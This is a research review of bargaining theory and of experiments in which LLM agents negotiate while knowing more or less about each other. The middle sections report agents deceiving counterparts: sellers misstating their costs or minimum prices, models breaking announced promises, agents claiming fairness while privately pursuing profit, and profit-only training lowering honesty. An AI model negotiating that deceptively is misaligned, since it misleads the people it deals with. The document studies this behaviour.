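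Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own. But Alice can include a clause that demands 70 if Bob has read the program and 50 if he hasn't. She reasons that someone who looks first probably intends to adapt, so a higher demand is likely to succeed. If Bob looks, he does best to accept 30. If he commits to demanding 50 without looking, he gets 50 when Alice's demand is compatible and 20 when it isn't. Committing without looking is better on average if he thinks the chance of compatibility is above one third. If that chance is 60 per cent, he expects 38 instead of 30, and four in ten talks end in a fight.

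Alice could do without the clause by watching the server and locking in a high demand as soon as Bob has looked. Either way, she has to know that he looked. If Bob could read her program without leaving a trace, he would lose nothing by reading it, as we would expect from Neyman's theorem. So a server that logs every visit could cause fights that a server without logs would prevent.

Bob's second option is to choose his program blindly but have it lower its demand if the two programs would otherwise clash. Alice can respond with a clause that demands more from any program that backs down. If Bob expects this, he again has a reason to prefer a program that doesn't adjust.

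The third option relies on Alice and Bob reasoning in the same way, in which case Bob might treat his own choice of a fair demand as determining Alice's choice too. DiGiovanni replies that two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still reach different decisions, because they model the problem differently, notice different evidence or use different calculation shortcuts.

Timing gives another reason to stay ignorant. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of AI bargaining, agents can make commitments before the talks and can open or close the channels through which they learn of each other's commitments. Alice may want to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet make credible. Meanwhile, Bob could commit to a high demand, but this would help him only if it influenced her. She might therefore visibly close her channel until she can make her program credible. The danger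 is that Bob may also close his.

These arguments about incentives are informal, and nobody has proved that AI agents would refuse to look. The model also leaves out reputation and the choices of human developers. If Bob expected to deal with many others, he might accept a fight now to discourage clauses like Alice's later, or he might value a record of openness.

Another reply is that Bob should commit to a policy that makes unfair demands unprofitable. He could demand 50 and accept a demand of 70 slightly less than 60 per cent of the time, so that demanding 70 would get Alice slightly less than 50 on average. DiGiovanni objects in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that this deters Alice only if she takes Bob's policy into account. If she has committed to 70 without looking at his policy, for the same reasons that Bob might commit without looking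 at hers, they will still fight at least four times in ten. DiGiovanni nevertheless expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, and thinks fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones because more kinds of agent accept them.

### Would capable agents predict each other anyway?

If each side could work out the other's program without reading it, neither would need to read it. Standard game theory in effect assumes that players can do this when it predicts that they will reach an equilibrium. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a formal argument for this assumption in 1993. They proved that rational players who meet repeatedly learn to play an equilibrium, provided that their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others really do.

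DiGiovanni doubts that this carries over to the disputes that matter most. Alice might try to forecast Bob's program from his past decisions, but he made those when he had different beliefs about other agents, and probably when less was at stake, so she has no obvious way to extrapolate from them. She also can't assume that Bob would do what she would do in his place, because rational agents may fall into several clusters with different habits of thought, and only agents in the same cluster could predict each other by introspection.

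This reply is convincing for a rare dispute between very different agents but much weaker for routine trade. If most buyers and sellers used agents built on the same few models, those agents would meet thousands of times under similar conditions, and many would in effect belong to the same cluster. Even then, good predictions would not determine who gets the larger share, because others may be able to exploit an agent they can predict.

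### Agreeing on a less harmful fight

If Alice and Bob can't rule out a clash, they could agree in advance to make it less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) introduced the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents play that leaves every side at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used.

In the dispute where A would win a fight with probability 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the two could commit to replacing any fight with a lottery that gives A the whole prize with probability 0.6. If talks fail, A gets 0.6 on average instead of 0.5, and B gets 0.4 instead of 0.3. Neither has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of a fair division.

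The two sides still have to agree on the lottery's odds. If A's strength is private information, a weak A will ask for the lottery a strong A would get, so they would first need a way to verify strength. Even when both know A's strength, B might insist on a lottery that gives A the prize with probability 0.55, which would also be better for both sides than a fight. Their original disagreement can then become a disagreement about which lottery to use.

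Each agent also needs its own reason to sign up. Bob might worry that Alice will demand more once she knows that a clash will be harmless. A renegotiation clause can prevent this. Bob's program bargains as it would have without the clause. When the demands clash, it switches to the lottery only if Alice's program demanded no more than it would have demanded from a program without the clause. If Alice asks for more because of the clause, she loses its benefits, so Bob avoids the trap in his second option.

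DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, proved that under certain conditions every agent will want to adopt a clause of this general kind out of self-interest. If all of them do, no agent ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others. For two nuclear powers that would both rather yield to any demand than face annihilation, this rules out annihilation. The guarantee is much weaker in an ordinary deal. If Alice and Bob can each demand the whole 100, conceding leaves nothing, so the theorem doesn't exclude a fight that leaves each with 20.

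The theorem also depends on strong conditions. Agents must commit independently of each other, every commitment must be fully credible, and no agent may expect the others to bargain harder because it has adopted the clause. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda lists several of these conditions as open problems. Bob has to verify what Alice's program would have demanded if his own had been different, which is harder than verifying what it does demand. According to the agenda, one of the published algorithms also needs reworking because it offers a fallback outcome unconditionally, which leaves it open to exploitation.

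Another problem is that agents who expect a lottery instead of a war may demand more from the start. In the agenda's example, an agent demands 60 per cent from everyone but would have demanded only 50 from a counterpart it knew would refuse the arrangement. The agent treats participants and non-participants alike, so nobody loses by joining. But when it meets an agent that refuses, its higher demand may cause a real fight.

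Some versions require less transparency. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, studies improvements based on promises that others can check afterwards, so nobody has to read a program beforehand. Another proposal is to give an agent a surrogate goal. For example, a factory owner could build a negotiating agent that cares slightly more about a worthless token than about the factory. An extortionist would then do better to threaten the token, and the owner would lose nothing important if the threat were carried out. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before any other commitments, since an agent with nothing real at stake would have less reason to keep its demands moderate.

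### Paying to learn one's own strength

A government that doesn't know its own strength may spend money on exercises or weapons tests to find out. Russia held its 1999 Zapad exercises partly to assess how aggressive its foreign policy should be. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can secretly spend resources to learn its own strength before its rival makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

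Suppose A's chance of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0.45 to 0.75, and fighting costs each side 0.1. At first neither side knows the true figure. If B is sure that A hasn't learned it, B offers 0.5, which A only just accepts. This offer gives A the most reason to learn, because even slightly good news would lead it to fight. Half the time A would find that it is stronger than average, and it would then gain 0.075 on average by fighting instead of accepting. Learning is therefore worth 0.0375 to A, so A will learn its chance of winning if doing so costs less than that.

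If B is sure that A has learned its strength, B raises its offer to 0.55 to avoid more fights. Against that offer, learning is worth only about 0.017 to A. When the cost of learning lies between these two figures, it is not stable for A always to learn or never to learn, so A learns some of the time and B makes an intermediate offer. The model's formulas give the following results.

| Cost of learning | Chance that A learns | B's offer | Risk of war |
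|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.017 | 100% | 0.55 | 33% |
| 0.025 | 93% | 0.53 | 38% |
| Just under 0.0375 | 86% | 0.50 | 43% |
| Above 0.0375 | 0% | 0.50 | 0% |

As the cost of learning rises, A learns less often, which by itself would reduce the risk of war. But A will accept the higher cost only if it expects a lower offer, and lower offers lead to more fights. Gibilisco and colleagues proved that the effect of lower offers outweighs the effect of less frequent learning when uncertainty is small compared with the costs of war, so the risk peaks at a moderate cost of learning. Like the example, the proof assumes that every level of strength in the range is equally likely.

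When uncertainty is large compared with the costs of war, the risk of war also peaks at a moderate cost of learning, but for a different reason. B would offer less to an A that knows its strength than to one that doesn't, and it makes the lower offer in the hope that A has learned it is weak. If A hasn't learned anything, it rejects the offer and B has started a war by accident. The added risk is small in the same example with fighting costs of 0.05 each, where war occurs 67 per cent of the time when the cost of learning is low and at most 68 per cent when it is moderate.

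AI tools for simulating battles or analysing weapons tests would presumably make it cheaper for states to learn their own strength. In the first example, a fall in the cost from 0.05 to 0.03 would raise the risk of war from zero to 40 per cent, and making the tools free would still leave it at a third. The risk arises because only A sees the results. If B saw them too, it could offer A exactly enough to prevent war.

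### Learning about the rival

AI forecasts of a rival would instead inform the side that makes the offer. *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) asks whether such information makes war less likely. Suppose A knows B's chance of winning, but B considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. As before, fighting costs each side 0.1. B demands 0.9 of the prize, and 80 per cent of disputes end in war.

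Now suppose B first sees the result of a skirmish, which it wins with the same probability as it would win the war. If B loses, it lowers its demand to 0.7, but the risk of war rises to 84 per cent. B is now less uncertain, but it has also learned that A is probably strong, and it doesn't lower its demand enough to make up for this. If B wins, it demands 0.92 and the risk falls to 67 per cent.

Fey proved that bad news raises the risk of war whenever the two sides' combined costs of fighting are below a quarter of the prize. Good news can raise the risk when those costs are above three quarters of the prize. More signals don't necessarily help. For any number of signals k, there are costs of fighting low enough that B receives news that makes war more likely with a probability of at least k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 as k grows. For any given costs, the risk falls to zero only as the number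 of signals grows without limit.

These theorems compare the risk of war after particular news with the risk after no news, so they don't show that gathering information makes war more likely overall. B is equally likely to win or lose the skirmish, so the average risk is about 76 per cent, which is lower than the original 80 per cent. Fey's formulas imply that a single signal reduces the average risk whenever the combined costs are below half the prize.

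The average can also rise, as it did in the strong-or-weak dispute when an imperfect check led B to gamble instead of making the safe offer. Whether a moderately accurate AI forecast prevents wars therefore depends partly on what the government using it would have done without it. The forecast may make a government more careful if it already takes large risks, but may lead it to gamble if it has been keeping the peace with generous offers.

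## Experiments that vary what AI bargainers know and measure whether they lie

The models above assume that players act in their own best interest given what they learn. LLM agents, large language models set up to act for someone, don't always do so. But researchers can put them through the same negotiation many times and change only what each side knows, which nobody can do with governments.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, compared ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in three simulated markets. They told every agent to maximise its own gains, and in the main experiments a single model played all the roles. Each agent knew its own values or costs, and the experimenters varied what it knew about the others.

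| Market | Least information | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter of two goods | Nothing about the other side's values | Which good the other side prefers | The other side's exact values |
| Sale of one item | The range that values and costs come from | Also whether any price would benefit both | The exact value and cost |
| Auction with three buyers and three sellers | Who is buying and who is selling | Also the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost | All exact values and costs |

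In the barter market, two agents who could see each other's stocks exchanged up to eight messages. In the sale, a buyer and a seller took turns naming prices, with a limit of two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. In the auction, every buyer submitted one bid and every seller one asking price, all simultaneously. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

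Information can help agents find a deal that creates value or help one of them capture more of that value. To separate these effects, Erdogan and colleagues scored both the best deal among the agents' proposals and the outcome they reached. The difference is value that the agents identified but failed to realise. For barter and auctions, the score is the total gain as a percentage of the maximum. For the sale, the score also rewards balance. An equal split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36 and no agreement scores 0.

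### Finding value and capturing it

Moving from coarse to full information had very different effects on different models.

| Market | Model | Realised gains, coarse | Realised gains, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barter | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Barter | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Barter | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| Barter | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
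| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

One of the barter markets shows how knowing the other side's exact values can reduce the total gain from trade. A has three units of X and one of Y, while B has one of X and three of Y. A values each X at 5 and each Y at 95. B values each X at 55 and each Y at 45. If they swap three X for three Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30, and the total of 300 is the most they can achieve. But if B gives only one Y for all three X, B gains 120 and A gains 80, for a total of 200. B can work out that A would accept this trade if it knows A's exact values. If it knows only that A prefers Y, it can tell that an equal swap helps both sides, but not that A would accept one Y for three X.

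The GPT-6 Sol agents behaved similarly. In markets where B had more to gain from lopsided trades, they made 1.50 counteroffers per negotiation that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total when they had full information, up from 0.63. B's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum and A's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Luna also made more of these counteroffers, but its total gains rose. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 already found nearly all the value when they knew only the rankings, so learning the exact values did little except give them a reason to haggle. Luna and Sonnet 5 had been missing more than a quarter of the value.

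In the auctions, finding value was hardly a problem. With either level of information, the pairs formed by the bids and asking prices could have produced over 99 per cent of the maximum gains. But when the bargainers knew each other's exact values, many bids were lower than the asking prices. Suppose a buyer values an item at 90 and the seller's cost is 40. If neither knows the other's figure, the buyer might bid 75 and the seller ask 55, and they trade at 65. If both know both figures, the buyer might bid only 50, which still covers the seller's cost, and the seller might ask 80, which is still below the buyer's value. They then don't trade, because the auction doesn't let them revise their offers.

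A and B had the same problem earlier, when one asked for 0.65 of the prize and the other for 0.45. Revealing exact values removes private information but leaves strategic uncertainty, and in these auctions it probably made that uncertainty worse by showing each agent how much there was to bargain over. The pattern of lost trades supports this explanation. In markets where the least valuable worthwhile trade would have gained 35 to 50, nine of the ten models completed fewer trades with full information. Where that gain was 2 to 8, several models completed more.

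In the sale of a single item, exact values often led to more deals but less equal ones. With a limit of four messages, GPT-5.1 agents' agreement rate rose from 70 to 93.3 per cent, but the average score of their agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, about what a 94–6 split would score. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents' agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent, but the average score fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Erdogan and colleagues count both results as worse performance because their score rewards balance. But any deal realises the whole surplus, so full information helped in both cases if the aim is to avoid failed bargaining.

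The side that moved first took most of the gains when talks were short. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other takes it or leaves it. In the deals that closed, GPT-5.1 sellers who knew the buyer's exact value kept 97.3 per cent of the surplus when they went first and 0.4 per cent when the buyer did. Many people would refuse such offers, as the ultimatum game experiments show, but these agents accepted them. With six messages, the sellers kept 74.5 per cent when they went first and 32.6 per cent when they went second. Most models reached more balanced deals when they had more messages, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7 per cent when they went first. At six messages, full information improved the overall score for seven of the ten models.

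GPT-5.1 agents also exploited the deadline. With full information, 17 of their 30 six-message talks reached the last possible offer, and in 13 of those 17 the agent demanded more than it had in its previous proposal. With coarse information, only five talks got that far.

The auction results held up when Erdogan and colleagues paired different models. All six pairings of four models realised less with exact values, by 5 to 15 percentage points. The main runs used low reasoning effort, so they may not represent what the same models do with more reasoning. The confidence intervals reflect differences between markets, not how much a model's answers vary when it faces the same market again.

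### When exact values helped

Full information was most useful when the agents would otherwise have struggled to find a good deal, which in the sale meant when the surplus was small. For example, two Claude Sonnet 5 agents bargained over an item that cost the seller $35 and was worth $41.40 to the buyer. Both knew that some price would benefit them both, but not which. The seller opened at $70 and the buyer at $32. When the seller came down to $55, the buyer tried to accept, although it had just concluded in its written reasoning that it should refuse, and the software blocked the deal. Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss in 8.9 per cent of its talks with the least information, 5.6 per cent with coarse information and none with full information.

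When different models bargained over a surplus of 15 or less, giving the models exact values raised every combination's average score by 8 to 78 points out of 100. When the surplus was above 35, exact values lowered the average scores of the three combinations that included GPT-5.1 by 13 to 28 points and raised those of the other three by 2 to 9.

Knowing the exact values also helped when there were many goods. A ranking is enough to show which way each good should move when there are two, but with ten, swapping everything that one side has more of achieves only 43 to 72 per cent of the maximum because some transfers destroy value. In the ten-good case, all ten models made better proposals with full information, and nine achieved higher realised gains. GPT-5.1 went from 63.8 to 80.4 per cent. Real negotiations with many terms, such as supply contracts or treaties, may resemble this case more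 than the sale of a single item.

Conversation could partly replace disclosure. In a small study of six barter markets, extending talks from two to twelve messages raised GPT-5.1's gains by 30.6 percentage points when the agents started with the least information, but by only 2.8 points when they started with exact values.

Finally, Erdogan and colleagues gave the information to a mediator, a third copy of the same model told to maximise the total gains. The mediator proposed one trade, which went ahead only if both agents privately accepted it. As mediators with exact values, all four models tested came close to the maximum. In direct talks on the same markets, all four did better with coarse information. When the mediator had little information, it did worse than direct talks because it couldn't ask questions. So it seems possible to use exact values to find a good trade without letting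 either bargainer exploit them. However, the mediator also had a different goal and procedure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who holds the information.

### Informed agents that mislead and still get a worse price

The experimenters supplied true information, but the agents could still make false claims. In one negotiation with the least information, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of $22.40 faced a GPT-5.1 buyer who valued the item at $26.60. The buyer offered $25. In its private reasoning, the seller noted that this would give it a profit of $2.60 and decided to push for more, then told the buyer that the offer was below its cost. The buyer reasoned that the seller's cost was probably above $25 and raised its offer to $26, but the seller refused again and the talks failed. The seller had misrepresented its reservation price to get a better deal, as Fearon's account would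 predict.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports an experiment on how common such behaviour is and whether it benefits the agent. Five models bargained against copies of themselves over cheap groceries such as rice and soap. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously submitted a price and a message. Once the buyer's price reached the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The experiment had four conditions, in which both agents, only the seller, only the buyer, or neither knew the other side's reservation price. Each agent always knew its own, and an agent that didn't know the other's knew the range it came from.

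Almost all talks succeeded in every condition. Theory for similar games predicts that a better-informed side will take most of the surplus, but the opposite happened for all five models.

| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both prices | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% |
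| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% |

The opening offers explain much of this. A buyer of rice who knows only that the seller's minimum is somewhere between $1.20 and $2.10 may open near $1.20, even if this seller can't go below $1.80. In about two-thirds of talks, uninformed agents opened with a price that the other side could not have accepted. Agents who knew both sides' limits did this about 6 per cent of the time when their opponent was equally well informed. The uninformed agents later made concessions, but their opening offers were so favourable to them that they still finished ahead. Informed agents made less aggressive opening offers and conceded more, perhaps because knowing that a deal was possible made them more likely to settle.

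This resembles the advantage of a player who can't adjust to its partner's demand because it can't see it. But the uninformed agents here had not committed to anything, and an informed agent could have held out. A better bargainer probably would have, so the result is a poor guide to how future agents will use an advantage. The result may also depend on the rules. In Erdogan and colleagues' auctions, the sellers' share fell when only the buyers had exact values and rose when only the sellers did, for all four models tested. In their shortest sales, which allowed only one offer, a seller who alone knew the exact figures gained from them when it made the offer. When the buyer made the offer, the seller gained nothing from them for nine of the ten models.

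Miceli-Barone and colleagues also had GPT-5.2, one of the five bargaining models, rate the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). A score of 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without lying. When only one side was informed, every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. GPT-5.2 also rated how readily the uninformed agents believed what they heard. These agents scored between 2.2 and 2.7 on a similar scale, which is slightly trusting. In one negotiation where each side knew only its own price, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about a dollar above its real one.

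The low honesty scores seem reliable, but the amount of outright lying is uncertain. A second judge, GLM 5.2, ranked the experiments in almost the same order but more readily labeled statements as lies. One of the researchers did the only human check, which covered 20 negotiations.

Misleading messages were not the main reason for the surprising prices. When GPT-5.2 agents could exchange only numbers, the uninformed buyer kept about half of its advantage, and the uninformed seller kept most of its own. Informed agents in these experiments therefore gained little by misleading their counterparts.

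Training can make an AI bargainer less honest. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it only for its own share of the surplus, with no explicit reward or penalty for deception. When they trained it as a buyer, the price moved in its favour by 45 per cent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. When they trained it as a seller, the price moved in its favour by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the training method, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. With one of the methods, the average price ended up above the most the buyer should have paid. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the two sides together lost up to 14 per cent of the surplus.

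Without messages, the trained buyer lost almost all of its price advantage. The trained seller still got its price but closed only 2.5 per cent of its deals instead of 63 per cent. Both seem to have relied on messages to get their terms accepted. The shift towards higher prices for sellers and lower ones for buyers also appeared with more expensive goods, but nobody has yet shown it in a larger model. If it also occurs in larger models, companies that train agents for profit will make the agents' claims less reliable and proof more valuable.

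### Private demand and a solved equilibrium

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, chose a bargaining problem with a known solution so that they could compare agents with a perfect bargainer. They ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each, a retailer and its supplier negotiate an order quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the supplier considers both equally likely. A retailer with high demand has a reason to pretend it is low, because the supplier would then ask for a lower payment.

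In equilibrium, the two sides agree after 1.25 rounds on average, because the offers quickly reveal the retailer's type. The LLM agents agreed in 98.9 per cent of negotiations and realised 95.4 per cent of the possible surplus, but took 2.98 rounds. After subtracting the value that the experiment specified was lost with each round of delay, they realised only 66.2 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the 66.2 per cent figure as a stress test, because a round of talks between LLM agents takes seconds and may cost a real firm almost nothing.

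The extra rounds came partly from suppliers making poor use of offers to draw out information. Suppliers who went first proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint between the high-demand and low-demand types, instead of an offer that would have revealed which type of retailer they faced. Retailers who went first mostly revealed their type, asking for 77.8 units on average when their demand was high and 41.6 when it was low.

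Some retailers tried to hide their type. Liang and Xu classified the agents' reasoning turn by turn and found that retailers with high demand tried to imitate those with low demand in 13.8 per cent of turns on average, compared with 1.3 per cent in the other direction. Retailers with low demand, who benefit from being recognised, tried to signal their type in 64.7 per cent of turns, compared with 21.9 per cent for those with high demand. Theory predicts both differences. But the agents imitated least when the retailer was impatient, which is when the equilibrium calls for it most, so they seem to use the tactic without working out when it is useful.

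A classifier also found cases in which an agent appealed to fairness in its messages while its private reasoning focused on its own profit. Sellers did this more often than buyers with Google's models, but less often than buyers with Alibaba's Qwen models.

Of the factors that Liang and Xu varied in their main experiment, patience had the largest influence on the split, accounting for 90 per cent of the explained variation. Both agents' instructions stated how much each side's gains would shrink with every round of delay. Retailers took 70.9 per cent of the surplus when they were patient and suppliers were not, and 40.2 per cent in the reverse case. In equilibrium, they would take about 91 and 13 per cent, respectively.

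Firms can write any level of patience into an agent's instructions, whatever delay actually costs them. Liang and Xu regard this as a tool for the firm that deploys the agent, but it also gives firms a reason to misrepresent how patient they are. In the experiment, each side accepted the other's stated patience because the experimenters had supplied it. In a real negotiation, every firm would like its agent to look patient, so the other side would have little reason to believe the claim unless it could inspect the agent's instructions.

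Strategy also varied with the choice of model. When copies of one model bargained with each other, the buyer's average share was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's. When the companies' leading models faced each other, Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3 per cent of the surplus as a seller, although it was among the most capable models in the study. A buyer who knew it faced Qwen3-Max would therefore have a useful forecast of how the seller would bargain, without reading any code. If such patterns last, firms may have a reason to hide which model they use. The agents received no such information, so the study doesn't show whether they could have exploited it.

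Liang and Xu also varied how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did. More reasoning shortened the talks but made no statistically significant difference to the undiscounted gains or the split. This makes it a little less likely that the low reasoning effort in Erdogan and colleagues' experiments explains their results. Older models without built-in reasoning sometimes agreed to deals that left one side with a loss. GPT-4o-mini agents did so in 36 per cent of negotiations, while the leading models never did when they bargained with copies of themselves.

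A bargainer who can't see the other side's reservation price can still draw it out through a series of offers. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament of 15,000 negotiations in which five leading models played both buyer and seller against each other. Each side's reservation price was private, and neither knew whether a deal was possible. The best-performing model opened far from its own limit and then conceded gradually. A seller who does this sells at a high price to the buyers who value the item most, and later sells to the others for less.

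Despite its tough bargaining, this model had both the highest share of the surplus and the highest rate of agreement. As a buyer, the most accommodating model took the smallest share and closed the fewest deals. Yale publicised the work in December 2026, promising "some of the clearest answers yet" about which system wins and why, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). The tournament doesn't show whether better information would have helped, because every agent had the same kind of information.

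Bergemann and colleagues also trained small models. Training them to copy examples of successful bargaining roughly doubled their share but led to fewer deals. Further training against a fixed opponent restored the lost deals but reversed part of the increase in share. These results, along with those of Miceli-Barone and colleagues on trained agents, suggest that the details of training strongly affect how often agents fail to agree, even when the goal is always profit.

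### Public promises

A side could also reduce uncertainty by announcing what it will do. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models stand by such announcements in six well-known games with three to five players. In one game, players decide whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. The prompt gave the model its own public announcement and those of the other players, then asked for its actual choice, with no penalty for breaking a promise.

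On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Some departures were harmless. For example, someone who promised to stay at home but goes to a nearly empty bar gains and hurts nobody. The models made this kind of departure 72.9 per cent of the time when it was possible, and gained at the group's expense 38.4 per cent of the time when they could. The number of players made little difference. Models with similar overall rates differed in how often their departures harmed the others.

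Another model read the explanations for more than 20,000 broken promises. For most models, most explanations showed little or no sign that the agent was aware of breaking its word. Shi and colleagues conclude that agents usually break promises because they pursue the best payoff without reflection, not because they plan to deceive. The evidence is thin, since the agents were asked only for brief reasoning, and an agent can notice that it is breaking a promise without writing that down.

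The researchers also assigned these promises rather than letting the models make their own, so that every model would face the same temptations. They then instructed the models to maximise their outcome. An agent might treat its own promise differently, especially if it expected to meet the same partners again. Still, the results give a rival little reason to believe an LLM agent's plan merely because the agent has announced it.

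### Agents that can see each other's strategies

These experiments vary or fix what agents know about values and payoffs, but they don't reveal rivals' strategies, and the auction results suggest how much that matters. The experimenters also decided who knew what. An agent could share or withhold facts in conversation, but it couldn't refuse an inspection or pay for one, so the experiments don't test the incentives to hide that appear in the models. Each agent also knew exactly what its own side wanted, whereas in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a market for real books, the main shortcoming was the agents' limited knowledge of their own users.

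AI negotiators might not use even good information about a rival's strategy. Cosentino and others (2026), cited by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, found that LLM negotiators form accurate beliefs about their opponents but fail to turn them into concessions. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four models with human negotiators and reports that people infer the other side's position and strategy and adapt, while the models start from extreme positions and aim for fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. The findings conflict on whether the models understand their opponents, but both imply that a more accurate forecast would not by itself produce a better deal.

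An LLM agent's prompt is often the closest thing it has to a written strategy. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for agents that then took part in over 180,000 negotiations. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that AI negotiators "can be exploited in ways humans cannot be exploited". An opponent who could read an agent's prompt would presumably find the agent easier to exploit, so a contestant would have good reason to keep a successful prompt secret.

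Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment comes closer to testing knowledge of strategies. LLM agents wrote programs after reading their opponents' previous ones, and the programs also received each other's current code when they ran. Besides the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents played a grid game in which a player earns a point for taking any coin, but the opponent loses two points if the coin is the opponent's colour. The grid game has no famous strategies that a model could have learned in training.

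Agents told to avoid deception and exploitation mostly wrote defences against being exploited, and they copied their opponents' methods more than the other agents did. Agents told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often. They gained little from it, which is encouraging because readable code gave them an obvious chance to plant misleading signals. But every agent in the main experiment had access to code, so the results don't show how much cooperation the access itself produced. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner mention an earlier experiment in which transparent agents trained by trial and error did not learn to cooperate.

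Reading an opponent's code was of little use before language models could do it. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. Analysing that code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it, and the organisers of a later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead. The best language models that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested predicted most strategies correctly from their code, which partly solves this problem.

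In the open-strategy game, people or other systems write the strategies and an LLM adjudicates between them. Two strategies that each promise to cooperate with similar ones can then recognise each other even if their wording differs, unlike programs that require an exact text match. The underlying dictator game is closer to bargaining than a prisoner's dilemma is, because it involves dividing a sum. But the recipient in a standard dictator game has to take whatever it gets. It can't hold out for 40 or commit to demanding 70, so the game can't show whether readable strategies would make talks fail less often.

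## Experiments with people who bargain under prediction or observation

Experiments have shown that what people know about each other's payoffs changes the deals they make. In *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979), Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs of people bargain over how to divide lottery tickets. Each person's tickets gave a chance of winning that person's own prize of a few dollars, and the two prizes could differ. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there are 100 tickets, each worth a 1 per cent chance, and that A's prize is $1 and B's is $3. An equal division is worth 50 cents to A and $1.50 to B on average, while giving A 75 tickets and B 25 is worth 75 cents to each. People who knew only their own prize mostly divided the tickets equally. When both knew both prizes, their agreements moved towards equal expected winnings, so the person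 with the smaller prize got more tickets.

The extra information also gave the bargainers something to disagree about. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) reports that 10 to 20 per cent of talks failed in experiments of this kind. Many of these failures happened because one side wanted equal numbers of tickets and the other wanted equal amounts of money, each preferring the rule that favoured it.

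### Predicting that talks will fail

Camerer and colleagues ran an experiment with 110 people at two Californian universities. In each of 120 rounds, a computer paired strangers and drew a sum for each pair to divide, from $1 to $6, with each whole-dollar amount equally likely. Only one player in each pair knew the sum. For ten seconds, both moved markers along a scale to propose how much the uninformed player should get. If the markers stayed together for 1.5 seconds, the players had a deal. Otherwise both got nothing. Everyone received their earnings from a random 15 per cent of the rounds, plus $5.

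The players agreed in 61 per cent of rounds, and the failures cost them about a third of the money available. Talks over small sums failed most often.

| Sum | Talks that failed | Predicted if every deal is an equal split | Predicted if sums of $4 or more always lead to a deal | Uninformed player's average share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 71% | 60% | $0.63 |
| $2 | 52% | 57% | 40% | $1.05 |
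| $3 | 46% | 43% | 20% | $1.44 |
| $4 | 31% | 29% | 0% | $1.77 |
| $5 | 27% | 14% | 0% | $1.93 |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% | $2.13 |

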